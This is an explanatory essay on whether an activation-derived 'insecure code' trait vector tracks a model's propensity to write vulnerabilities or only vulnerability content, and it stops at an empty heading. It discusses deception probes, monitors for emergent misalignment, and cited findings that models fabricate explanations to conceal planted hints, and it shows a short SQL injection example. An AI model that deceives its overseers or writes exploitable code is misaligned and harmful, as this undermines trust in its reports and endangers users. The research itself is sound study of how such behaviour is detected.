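# Does a trait vector for writing insecure code measure a model's propensity or only the content of vulnerabilities?

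## What is a trait vector, and what is in doubt about one for insecure code?

A trait vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that researchers associate with a tendency in its behaviour, such as malice, flattery or, in this report, writing code with security flaws. To find it, they have the model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, record its activations each time, and subtract the average under one set of instructions from the average under the other. Many papers call the result a persona vector. Its main attraction is that a quick calculation on the model's activations gives a number that should track the trait, so nobody has to generate and grade thousands of answers.

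For a trait as narrow as "writes insecure code", that number may reflect the model's propensity, meaning the probability that it writes vulnerable code in response to a stated set of ordinary requests. Or it may reflect content, meaning that the text the model is processing contains or discusses a flaw, regardless of who wrote it. For example, a model used to review other people's code for vulnerabilities processes many of them but may rarely write one.

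### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses two open models that are typical of this literature. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

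Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list it receives. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It has to carry everything that later layers need, including the topic, the grammar, the programming language, the user's request, and whatever makes the model favour one continuation over another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped how activations vary as a model plays hundreds of different characters. The main components of that variation accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in ordinary chat responses, across three models. They suggest that the rest likely holds information about the content and syntax of the response.

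A list of 3,584 numbers is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and the difference between two points gives a direction. Trait vectors rest on the hypothesis that high-level properties of text and behaviour correspond, at least roughly, to such directions.

### The recipe

*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the trait vector method its current form. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) follows it closely in a study of automated grading.

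1. Write contrast prompts. For each trait there are five instructions that call for it and five that call for its opposite.
2. Generate answers. Each instruction goes into the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's message, and the model answers 20 questions chosen to bring the trait out.
3. Filter. A second language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for whether it shows the intended trait and for whether it is coherent. Only answers with at least 50 on both scores stay in.
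4. Record and average. The researchers run each surviving prompt and answer through the model again and average the activations over the tokens of the answer, at every layer.
5. Subtract the mean of the negative set from the mean of the positive set.

In symbols, let $h_\ell$ be the activation of one answer at layer $\ell$, averaged over its tokens. A bar marks the mean over a whole set of answers, with a plus for the set that shows the trait and a minus for the set that lacks it:

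$$v_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{+} - \bar{h}_\ell^{-}$$

This difference in means gives one vector per layer, and researchers usually work with one from a layer near the middle of the model. They differ in where they read the activation. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) takes it at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer.

The recipe can fail to produce a vector. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract an "evil" vector from the open model gpt-oss-20b, but the model refused to produce evil answers, which left the positive set empty. When the recipe succeeds, the result depends heavily on the examples. Bodin and colleagues used the same arithmetic to compute refusal vectors from seven datasets, with 128 refusals and 128 compliant examples from each. On the model Tülu-3-8B, the share of prompts on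 which steering could flip the model's response ranged from 0.73 for the weakest dataset to 0.99 for the strongest.

The calculation behind trait vectors predates the term. *VSPO* (2026) places it within representation engineering, the study of meaningful directions in activations, and describes a development from activation addition to contrastive activation addition and then to persona vectors. Activation addition used the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) that each of these pairs was a multiple-choice question with a different answer letter appended to each copy, and that the activations were taken at the answer letter.

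### What each use of the vector assumes

Two further formulas cover most of what people do with a trait vector. The projection says how far an activation lies along it:

$$s = h_\ell \cdot \frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model generates text, with a coefficient $\alpha$ that sets the strength and the sign:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

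In a toy example, each activation has two numbers instead of 3,584. If the positive answers average $(3, 1)$ and the negative ones average $(1, 1)$, the vector is the difference, $(2, 0)$. Its second entry is 0 because the second number has the same average in both sets. An activation of $(2.5, 4)$ then has a projection of 2.5, and steering with $\alpha = 2$ moves it to $(6.5, 4)$.

Researchers use the projection to monitor models. Lu and colleagues track it turn by turn through a conversation to catch a model drifting out of its usual assistant character. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found that directions for sycophancy and deception were strongly active while models gave false explanations of their own answers, and took this as a sign of a systematic pattern. Such readings assume that a high projection reflects what the model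 is doing or is inclined to do. If the deception direction also responds to deception as a subject, merely discussing deception could raise the projection.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) guards against part of this. It monitors for emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. The researchers give a model the same 115 neutral prompts at successive points in its training and project the activations at the last input token onto seven trait directions. Since the prompts never change, any shift in the projections has to come from the model. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. But it works by fitting a statistical model from the seven projections to measured rates of misbehaviour.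 That fit would be just as good if the "power-seeking" direction tracked something else that happened to change at the same time, so the monitor's accuracy doesn't show that the direction is labelled correctly.

Steering assumes that the direction has a causal role in the behaviour. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, report that adding an "evil" vector to the base model OLMo-3-7B raised the judge's score for evil by 11.2 points, from a baseline of 1.5 out of 100. This is evidence that the vector influences what the model writes, but weaker evidence about what the vector represents, because steering can also make a model's output worse in general. When Wu and Henriksson steered the small model Qwen3-4B towards the opposite of each of seven traits, the quality of its answers fell every time, and "factual" and "serious" were among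 the worst affected. A vector that only made a model worse at programming might well raise the number of vulnerabilities in its code.

Screening training data turns the gauge on text that the model did not write. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compare two ways of doing it. For a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the vector filter is the plain dot product $v \cdot a(x, y)$, where $a$ is the activation. The projection difference first subtracts the activation for the answer $y'$ that the model would have given anyway:

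$$v \cdot \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

The assumption is that training on high-scoring text pushes the model towards the trait. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) says earlier work on persona vectors found strong correlations between such scores and later changes in behaviour. But the correlation does not always hold. Kowal and colleagues used an "evil" vector to look for harmful examples in a set of flawed solutions to school mathematics problems, and the filter sometimes failed entirely, presumably because bad arithmetic does not look malicious.

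For insecure code, some of these assumptions can hold while others fail. A vector that responds only to vulnerabilities would work well for keeping vulnerable code out of a training set, but poorly for monitoring what a model is likely to write. Yet researchers commonly treat one vector as suitable for several uses. For example, *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), which computes its vectors from labelled sentences, states that each can be used to detect a behaviour or to induce it.

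### The recipe applied to insecure code

Suppose the trait is "writes code with security vulnerabilities". The positive instructions tell the model to write code that an attacker could exploit, the negative ones tell it to write secure code, and the questions are ordinary programming requests. One of them might ask for a Python function that looks up a user by name in a database. An answer from the positive side could contain this line:

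```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

and one from the negative side this:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The unsafe line inserts the visitor's input directly into the text of the database command. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, which changes the command's meaning so that the database returns every user in the table. The safe line sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name as data whatever characters it contains. Both lines return the same result when a visitor enters an ordinary name.

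A judge, or a program that scans code for flaws, then keeps the positive answers that contain vulnerable code and the negative answers that don't. Subtracting the mean activation over the negative answers from the mean over the positive ones gives the insecure-code vector.

Researchers have also built contrast sets for code without the opposed instructions. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) uses 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) returns to the multiple-choice format, with two candidate programs that match in task, language and file context and differ only in security. Its vector hardly changed after about 50 pairs, which shows that the estimate is stable but does not rule out a mixture of propensity and vulnerability content.

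### The doubt

Subtraction removes what the positive and negative answers share and keeps everything in which they differ on average. In the insecure-code case they differ in at least two respects. Under the positive instruction the model was disposed to write a vulnerable query, and under the negative one it was not. And the positive text contains a vulnerable query (as well as an instruction that asks for one), while the negative text does not. If each respect has its own direction, $u_P$ for propensity and $u_C$ for content, the recipe returns something like

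$$v \approx p\,u_P + c\,u_C$$

with unknown weights $p$ and $c$. Nothing in the five steps reveals the weights. One of them could be close to zero.

The definitions in use tend to describe a propensity. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for instance, treat a persona as "a behavioral disposition of a language model". But the judge scores text, and the activations come from the model as it processes that text. Removing the opposed instructions only partly solves this problem. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) builds its vector for an unsafe persona from contrasting responses to identical prompts that do not mention the persona, but the responses still differ in content.

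A vector for a broad trait is less likely to capture only the content of its examples, because the examples vary. Malicious answers can concern a lost wallet, a rival at work or a sick relative, so they share no single topic, although they may share hostile language. Examples of insecure code vary much less. Every answer in the positive set contains a security flaw, whichever of the twenty programming questions it answers, and averaging over more questions will not remove a feature that all the answers share.

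*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* distinguishes the model's traits from the user's. It extracts one vector from prompts in which the model shows a trait and another from prompts in which the user shows it, then uses the difference between them. A similar question arises for code, because the usual extraction method could produce a vector for either propensity or content. Two cases could help tell which it is. In the first, a user gives a careful model a login page that contains the unsafe query above and asks it to find the bug. The text contains a flaw, but the model has little tendency to write one. In the second, a user asks a careless model for a new lookup function, and the reading is taken before the model writes any code. The text contains no flaw, but the model will probably write one. A vector for propensity should give a higher reading in the second case, and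 a vector for content should give a higher reading in the first.

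## What do "propensity" and "content" mean, and why do the usual checks not separate them?

An activation can lie far along the insecure-code vector for four reasons, and only one of them concerns how often the model writes vulnerable code when nobody has mentioned vulnerabilities.

A high reading can occur simply because the text is about security. If a user asks what SQL injection is and the model explains it correctly with a safe query as its example, the conversation discusses attackers and databases but contains no flaw. A high reading can also occur because the model recognizes flawed code, as a code reviewer must, and its activations differ from what they would be for the safe version of the same code. Finally, the reading can come from an instruction or a role. The prompt may ask for a login page with a vulnerability for a security class, or tell the model to play a programmer who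 never thinks about attackers. The reading can then be high before any code is written, and if the model complies, that is mainly evidence that it follows instructions.

Topic, recognition and instruction are all forms of content, because each is a fact about the text in front of the model. The remaining possibility is that the vector measures propensity, which is how often the model writes vulnerable code. Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 ordinary programming requests, none of which mentions security, and a scanner finds vulnerabilities in 120 of the answers. The model's propensity on that set of requests is 0.12.

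Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours, but they object to measuring them with a single rate like the one used here. A rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. For example, a test with many database requests gives more opportunities for SQL injection than one with many sorting tasks. A rate can also confuse propensity with capability, since a model may write an unsafe query because it doesn't know a safe one. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead estimate a model's position on a scale, using tasks annotated with the range of tendencies that would lead to success. They found that estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. The definition used here is cruder. It fixes the set of requests and counts flaws whatever their cause,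 because an attacker can exploit a flaw whether it came from ignorance or carelessness.

### A disposition can be present without showing

A propensity is a kind of disposition, and philosophers have long studied cases where a disposition and its display don't match. The simplest analysis holds that a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the standard counterexamples. Most people would say that a glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but a blow would not break it because the packing masks the disposition. In the opposite case, from David Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish isn't fragile, but the person's reaction mimics fragility by making the dish break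 whenever it is struck.

Both cases have close counterparts in code. A system prompt that tells a careless model to pass user input to the database separately from the query acts like the packing material, because the flaws disappear but return when someone deletes the prompt. An instruction to write exploitable code is more like the styrofoam hater, since it gets flawed code out of a careful model. The extraction recipe gets its positive examples the same way.

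Choi and Gundersen reject the counterexamples. They reply that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not simply when struck. By the same reasoning, a model with a malicious instruction in its prompt is disposed to write flawed code as long as the instruction stays there. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) comes close to this view in practice, because it uses system prompts to shift a model along a scale and then estimates the shifted propensity from the model's answers. The disagreement matters less once the condition is explicit. Here the condition is an ordinary request with no instruction about security, because a developer wants to know what the model does when nobody has asked for a flaw.

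Dispositions also come in degrees. Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to behave in some way under a condition if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases that meet the condition. This is close to the definition of propensity above and allows for exceptions. A model that writes a flaw in 12% of its answers still has the tendency when it writes the other 88%. *Minkish dispositions* treats it as entirely familiar that a thing might not display its disposition even when the trigger occurs.

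A careless model still has a tendency to write insecure code while it discusses poetry, but that tendency is then stored in its weights (the fixed numbers that training produced), and its activations on a poem may hold no trace of it. Activations can hold a momentary state that makes a flaw more likely in the current answer. A vector for propensity would have to detect that state, so that its average reading over ordinary requests rose and fell with the model's rate of flaws.

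### A toy model

Suppose an activation has only two parts: $c$ units along a content direction and $p$ units along a propensity direction at right angles to it. Here $c$ lumps together topic, recognition and instruction, while $p$ is the momentary state that makes the model's next piece of code more likely to have a flaw. Suppose also that the contrast prompts raise $c$ by 3 and $p$ by 1. If the negative answers average $(0, 0)$ and the positive ones $(3, 1)$, then

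$$v = (3, 1), \qquad \lVert v \rVert^2 = 3^2 + 1^2 = 10$$

and content makes up 9/10 of the vector's squared length. The projection of an activation $(c, p)$ is $(3c + p)/\sqrt{10}$, which gives these readings:

| What the model is doing | Activation $(c, p)$ | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Answering an ordinary request safely | (0, 0) | 0 |
| About to write a flaw on an ordinary request | (0, 1) | 0.32 |
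| Reviewing somebody else's flawed code | (3, 0) | 2.85 |
| Writing flawed code because the prompt demands it | (3, 1) | 3.16 |

The reviewer has no inclination to write a flaw, but its reading on the vector is nine times that of the model that is about to write one. A monitor built on this vector would therefore flag code review and miss the event it was meant to catch. Steering with the same vector still works, because adding it once to $(0, 0)$ gives $(3, 1)$, which raises $p$ by as much as the malicious instruction did.

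### What the usual checks would find

Researchers commonly support a trait vector by showing that it separates the examples, that its readings correlate with a judge's scores, or that steering with it changes behaviour, and the toy vector passes all three checks.

One check is separation, or how cleanly a direction sorts the two groups of examples. If each activation varies around its group's average with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, the two averages are 3.16 units, or 6.3 standard deviations, apart along $v$. They are 6 standard deviations apart along the pure content direction and only 2 along the pure propensity direction. Ranking the three directions by separation would therefore put the pure propensity direction last, although it is the only true measure of propensity among them.

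*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that separation, the gap between the groups relative to their spread, is associated with successful steering. It takes clear separation as a sign that the model encodes the state of the behaviour by position on the line. In the toy, though, position on the line mostly encodes content. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation across 50 behaviours between the raw size of the gap and how well the vector steered.

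Correlation between projections and trait scores often cannot separate propensity from content, because the experimenter's instruction drives both the projections and the scores. Suppose the malicious instruction varies in strength from $g = 0$ to $g = 1$, so that the average activation is $(3g, g)$ and the judge finds more flaws as $g$ rises. The projection on $v$ is then exactly proportional to $g$, but so are $c$ alone and $p$ alone. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used such a test for persona vectors. Another model wrote system prompts at five levels of trait expression, five prompts per level, and the projections rose linearly with the level, which the paper counts as validation. But the level is the strength of the instruction, so a vector that tracked only instructions should give the same straight line. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026)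 relies more heavily on such measurements, using projections on persona directions to estimate a model's personality.

Steering is the strongest of these checks because it changes what the model does. But in the toy example, only $p$ affects whether the code has a flaw, so steering with $(3, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ or $(30, 1)$ changes the rate of flaws by the same amount. We therefore can't tell from successful steering how much content the vector contains.

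Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version. For small interventions, adding $\alpha v$ changes the model's output scores by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ records how each score responds to each number in the activation. If some other vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

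and the outputs cannot distinguish $v$ from $v + v_0$. Their result covers every output score at once. A test that only counts vulnerabilities is easier to fool, since the extra component may change comments and variable names as long as the count stays the same.

Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. On two models and five traits, vectors from the usual subtraction and from a second method had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects always differed little. (The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites.) Vectors with a negative cosine should change behaviour in partly opposite ways, so the similar results may mean that neither vector had much effect.

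*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) suggests that quite different vectors can produce the same kind of behaviour. Luikham extracted one set of directions from a model that had instructions to deceive (instructed) and another from scenarios that only gave it a reason to (spontaneous). At the last token of the prompt, the two directions for fabrication had a cosine of 0.05. In the scenarios without instructions, steering raised a judge's score for fabrication from 6.2 out of 100 to 84.8 with the instructed direction and to 45.9 with the spontaneous one. The match between the cosine and the steering results is loose, because the cosine is from layer 35 and the steering used layers 19 to 32, and all the results come from one model.

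In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the toy case in a real model. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and skewed the training data so that about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. The resulting vector, a close relative of the difference in means, had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of that topic, so topic made up about 72% of its squared length. Its steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency and relevance on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Unsteered models in their main experiments scored only 0.15 to 0.17, so a vector made mostly of topic still seems to have steered the model, though badly.

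Removing directions that the target concept shares with other concepts in the data recovered most of the loss. This would probably not help with insecure code. The security flaw appears only in the positive examples, so the filter would keep it as part of the target.

Even a strong steering effect is little evidence of how often a model does something unprompted. Zeng and colleagues mapped 53 traits in two models and found that steering had the largest effect on traits the models seldom showed by default. In Qwen3-8B, nine traits of a good task-completing agent were already strong and gained 3.8 points on average, compared with 21.4 for a group of general traits such as sarcasm and hyperbole. So a vector that sharply increases vulnerabilities could well come from a model that hardly ever writes them.

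### What the toy model assumes

The numbers 3 and 1 are invented. If the contrast prompts had moved content by 1 and propensity by 3, the vector would still have separated the examples equally well, tracked the judge's scores and steered the model. So the toy example shows that these checks would pass in both cases, but it gives no reason to think that content dominates in a real model.

It also assumes that the representation is linear, meaning that the parts add up and each keeps the same direction everywhere. A real model might represent an SQL injection differently from a hard-coded password, in which case there is no single $c$.

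The right angle matters too. If the content and propensity directions overlap with cosine $\rho$, the ratio between the reviewer's reading and that of the model about to write a flaw becomes

$$\frac{9 + 3\rho}{1 + 3\rho}$$

which is 9 at $\rho = 0$ but 4.2 at $\rho = 0.5$. Some overlap is plausible. Training teaches a model to predict text, and a file with one unsafe query presumably tends to contain others, so recognising a flaw is useful for predicting the next one. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested part of a similar assumption on mathematics problems. Its method removes information about the particular question from a steering vector, on the premise that this information is roughly orthogonal to the behaviour. The removed component did predict the subject of the problem better than the remainder did, by 14 points at the setting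 that the method uses. But removing it added only 0.8 points to the method's results, and the paper says the test does not establish that contamination of the vector lies in that component.

Finally, the toy example assumes that $p$ affects behaviour and $c$ does not. If content also affects behaviour, for instance because representing a flaw in the context makes a model more likely to write more flawed code, then steering could succeed with the vector $(3, 0)$, which contains no propensity.

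### The case for each reading

One natural argument for the propensity reading is that the model wrote the positive answers itself. The activations are the ones from which it chose each next token, so they must contain whatever made it choose the unsafe query. Contrasts can also hold the text constant. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes (simple classifiers on activations) to detect deception, using the same opening of a factual statement under an honest and a deceptive system prompt. They cut off the last five tokens so that the probe's input didn't show whether the statement came out true. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They conclude that the prompts capture an intent to deceive rather than particular content.

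That rules out the text of the answer as the explanation, but not the instruction, which was the only thing that differed. The probes did carry over to some extent to richer scenarios, with an average score of 0.689 across ten datasets using the default prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, where the model lies under pressure about facts it knows, they scored 0.374, worse than chance, and reached 0.697 only with prompts written for dishonesty under pressure. Luikham's steering result is better evidence for propensity, because directions from instructed deception strongly affected scenarios that contained no instruction to deceive.

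The main argument for the content reading is that the contrast set contains no ordinary requests. Every answer follows an instruction about security, and the judge keeps only those that comply. This guarantees a difference in content but not a difference in what the model would do without the instruction. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a vector meant to improve reasoning about whether one sentence contradicts another. Success on the contradiction items almost always coincided with the output "contradiction", so subtracting failures from successes mostly produced a preference for one label over the other.

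Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes for the same weakness by running them on harmless falsehoods. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of sarcastic remarks, answers in a game of "wrong answers only" and lies that an actor recites in rehearsal, but fewer than 36% of lies that the model translated or paraphrased. A probe that detected lies in the text should have flagged those too, so these probes may have been responding to the role that the prompt set up. Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to show discriminant validity, that is, to check that a measure stays low for things that only resemble its target. For an insecure-code vector, the obvious case to check is code review.

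Without other evidence, we should expect a trait vector to be a mixture, because the subtraction keeps every average difference and it would be a coincidence if all but one were zero. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) found that difference-in-means vectors had semantically scattered effects on a model's output, while the components it separated out gave tight, distinct clusters. Luikham's directions also look like a mixture when he computes them over the tokens of the response. The instructed and spontaneous directions then had cosines of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, against about 0.01 by chance. Squaring these cosines shows that the two directions share about 27% of their squared length for fabrication and 19% for omission. The shared part is the natural candidate for a tendency to deceive that does not depend on being told to, but it could also be the recognition that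 a statement is false, which both settings involve.

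## How can content enter the vector when it is extracted?

The extracted vector includes every average difference between the positive and negative answers. The instructions, questions, judge and choice of tokens can each create such a difference.

### The instructions and the questions

The malicious and secure instructions differ by design. A transformer computes each token's activation from that token and everything before it, so the system prompt influences the activation of every token in the answer. The model follows an instruction in both cases, so the general state of following one should cancel in the subtraction. The vector still contains whatever is specific to the malicious instruction, including the idea of an attacker and the role of a malicious programmer.

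Contrast prompts often differ in more than the trait. In one pair from Venkatesh and Kurapath, the formal prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance, and the informal one asks for a text to a friend about the quarter. A vector from such pairs could capture formality or the difference between emails and text messages. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences per trait, matched in length, topic and syntax. A secure and an insecure function can match even more closely, but the line that differs is the vulnerability, so a vector from such pairs could still capture the content of the code.

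*PERSONA* (2026) varied the language model that writes the contrast prompts and found that the vectors remained effective across model families and sizes. Their effectiveness therefore doesn't depend on the quirks of a single prompt-writing model. But every such model starts from a description of the trait, and a description of insecure code will presumably lead all of them to mention vulnerabilities.

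*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) considers whether its vector tracks compliance with the persona prompt instead of the model's preferences. The vector came from the model's ordinary assistant persona, yet it could steer the choices of all six personas in the experiment. On open-ended prompts, it appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. A compliance vector would also strengthen whichever persona the prompt sets up, although the paper offers evidence against this interpretation. For code, a compliance vector would make the model follow its security instruction more closely, whether the instruction is malicious or careful.

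The subjects of the questions can enter the vector if the judge rejects answers unevenly, even though the model answers the same questions under the malicious and secure instructions. Suppose half the questions concern databases, where SQL injection is an easy flaw to write, and half concern sorting, where there is little to exploit. Under the malicious instruction, 90% of the database answers and 30% of the sorting answers contain a flaw and pass the filter. Under the secure instruction, 90% of both kinds pass. Database questions then make up 75% of the positive set but only 50% of the negative set, so the vector includes a quarter of the average difference between database answers and sorting answers. Researchers can prevent this by subtracting within each question before averaging across questions, and by dropping any question that has passing answers under only one instruction. That could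 leave too little data, since the original recipe starts from only 200 answers, according to *Steering at the Source* (2026).

### The judge's filter

The filter also discards information about how readily the model showed the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted an "evil" vector from OLMo-3-7B with three prompt formats. 72% of the generated pairs passed the filter when the prompt described a character, 28% when it began a story and 14% when it began a dialogue. In all three cases, every positive answer included in the average expressed evil, regardless of how often the model had produced such answers.

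The three prompt formats gave quite different vectors, with a cosine below 0.5 between any two, although all of them steered the model towards evil. The choice of judge seems to matter far less than the prompt format, since replacing GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave cosines of 0.93 to 0.99 between vectors from the same format. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also compared their vectors with random directions and with vectors computed after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of these controls. This shows that the correct labels matter, but the content of the answers differs between the two labels just as propensity does.

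Code adds a complication because it contains comments and variable names that describe it. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of security flaws in generated cryptographic code, instructs its judge to ignore comments and reassuring variable names such as `secure_key`, which makes the score more reliable. If researchers used such a judge for extraction, though, the comments and names would stay in the answers, and their tokens would still count towards the average.

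### Before the answer or across it

Wu and Henriksson compute three versions of each trait vector. One averages over the prompt's tokens, another averages over the answer's tokens, and the third uses only the prompt's last token. The prompt average would largely reflect the wording of the instruction, so comparing the other two is more useful.

An average over the answer can include the flaw, the comments around it, the lasting influence of the instruction, and any effect of safe and unsafe code differing in length. Once the model has written an unsafe query, every later token belongs to a program that already has a flaw. The state that led to the flaw may also be present, but probably in few tokens. If the choice between a safe and an unsafe query takes up ten tokens of a 300-token answer, those ten contribute a thirtieth of the average.

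The last token of the prompt comes before any code, so its activation cannot contain a flaw in the answer. It can contain the instruction, the subject of the request, and any plan or inclination that the prompt has already set up, but not a state that forms only when the model reaches the database call. Because sampling happens afterwards, the activation is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If a model answers one request 100 times and writes a flaw in 12 of the answers, the activation at this position cannot be used to separate those 12 from the other 88, so any contrast here has to come from differences between prompts.

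In the usual recipe, the main such difference is the instruction. In Luikham's study of deception, when the scenarios gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to, a probe at the last prompt token separated deceptive from honest answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Over the tokens of the answer, the accuracy was 0.934. But the directions that Luikham computed at the last prompt token were the best for steering. And a probe trained at that token on instructed deception recognised spontaneous deception in the answers with an accuracy of 0.893. That probe must therefore detect more than the wording of the instruction, perhaps an intention to deceive or only the idea of deception.

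Hao and colleagues inserted a hint into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to make it leave an obvious item off a list, such as Einstein from the greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then asked the model why the item was missing. Some hints gave a plausible excuse and others declared hatred of humans. The model acknowledged the hint in 14.2% of cases with plausible hints and 1.0% of cases with hateful ones. Otherwise, it usually made up another reason. For 50 such lists, the researchers projected the model's activations onto vectors for sycophancy, evil and dishonesty, both at the last prompt token and averaged over the explanation.

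The highest correlations Hao and colleagues report with the trait vectors were 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonesty. Sycophancy was also the most consistently ahead when averaged over the explanation. These figures are maxima across the missing items and cover only fabricated explanations, so they do not show how far an honest explanation would have projected. Dishonesty came last, which is odd because it is the trait closest to the behaviour. All three readings varied considerably with the missing item, and were high for Kant and Nintendo but lower for Alan Turing. Hao and colleagues attribute this partly to the semantic content of the question. The wording of the hints seems to have mattered less, since the maximum for evil was 0.44 after the hateful hints and 0.43 after the plausible ones.

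### When prompts barely change the code

A contrast between prompts tells us about propensity only if the prompts change what the model does. Manolov and colleagues tested this for cryptographic code with 150 programming tasks, each in an insecure, a neutral and a secure version. Seven models answered every version five times. The table gives the percentage of neutral answers with at least one vulnerability, and how many percentage points the other two framings added or removed:

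| Model | Neutral rate (%) | Change with insecure framing | Change with secure framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 71.3 | +13.2 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 53.7 | +9.2 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | +8.3 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B v1.5 | 76.1 | +5.6 | −2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7 | −7.8 | −7.2 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.6 | −8.3 | +0.1 |

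Across all models, 76.9% of programs were vulnerable with insecure framing, 74.2% with neutral prompts and 71.7% with secure framing, a spread of 5.2 percentage points. Three models wrote fewer vulnerable programs with insecure framing than with neutral prompts, and GPT-5.1 Codex's rate fell by 8.3 points. The gap between secure and insecure framing was larger, at 8 to 12 points, for the three open 7B models, the kind from which researchers usually extract vectors.

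Suppose someone extracted a vector from such prompts without filtering the answers. Let $r^+$ and $r^-$ be the shares of vulnerable answers on the two sides, $d$ the average difference in activation between a vulnerable answer and a safe one, and $w$ the difference that the prompts make to every answer. If these effects simply add up, the vector is

$$v = w + (r^+ - r^-)\,d$$

With the pooled rates, this is $w + 0.052\,d$. If $w$ and $d$ were perpendicular and equal in length, $d$ would make up about 0.3% of the vector's squared length, and nearly all of the rest would come from the prompts.

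Filtering changes the rates to $r^+ = 1$ and $r^- = 0$, which gives $v = w + d$. This is much better for representing vulnerable code, but $d$ includes the flaw's presence in the text as well as any state that caused it, so the filter adds one kind of content along with propensity. Filtering would also bring back the problem with the questions, because only 28.3% of answers with secure framing were free of vulnerabilities, and these presumably came mostly from tasks that are easy to do safely.

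The framing in this benchmark was milder than the instructions in the persona recipe. Manolov and colleagues designed the insecure versions to be "plausible rather than adversarial". They contain the kind of bad advice developers give, such as disabling certificate validation for compatibility or hardcoding a secret for simplicity, rather than direct requests for exploitable code. The measure also understates the effect. An answer counts as vulnerable if it has any of 58 types of flaw, and about three quarters of the neutral answers had at least one. The secure versions often prevented the flaw they targeted, but other flaws remained.

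Stronger instructions may well have a larger effect. In Luikham's experiments, the average fabrication score was 92.8 out of 100 under an explicit instruction to fabricate and 0.0 under an instruction to be honest. With a contrast that large, even an unfiltered vector would contain most of $d$, but a more explicit instruction probably also increases $w$.

### What a base model can supply

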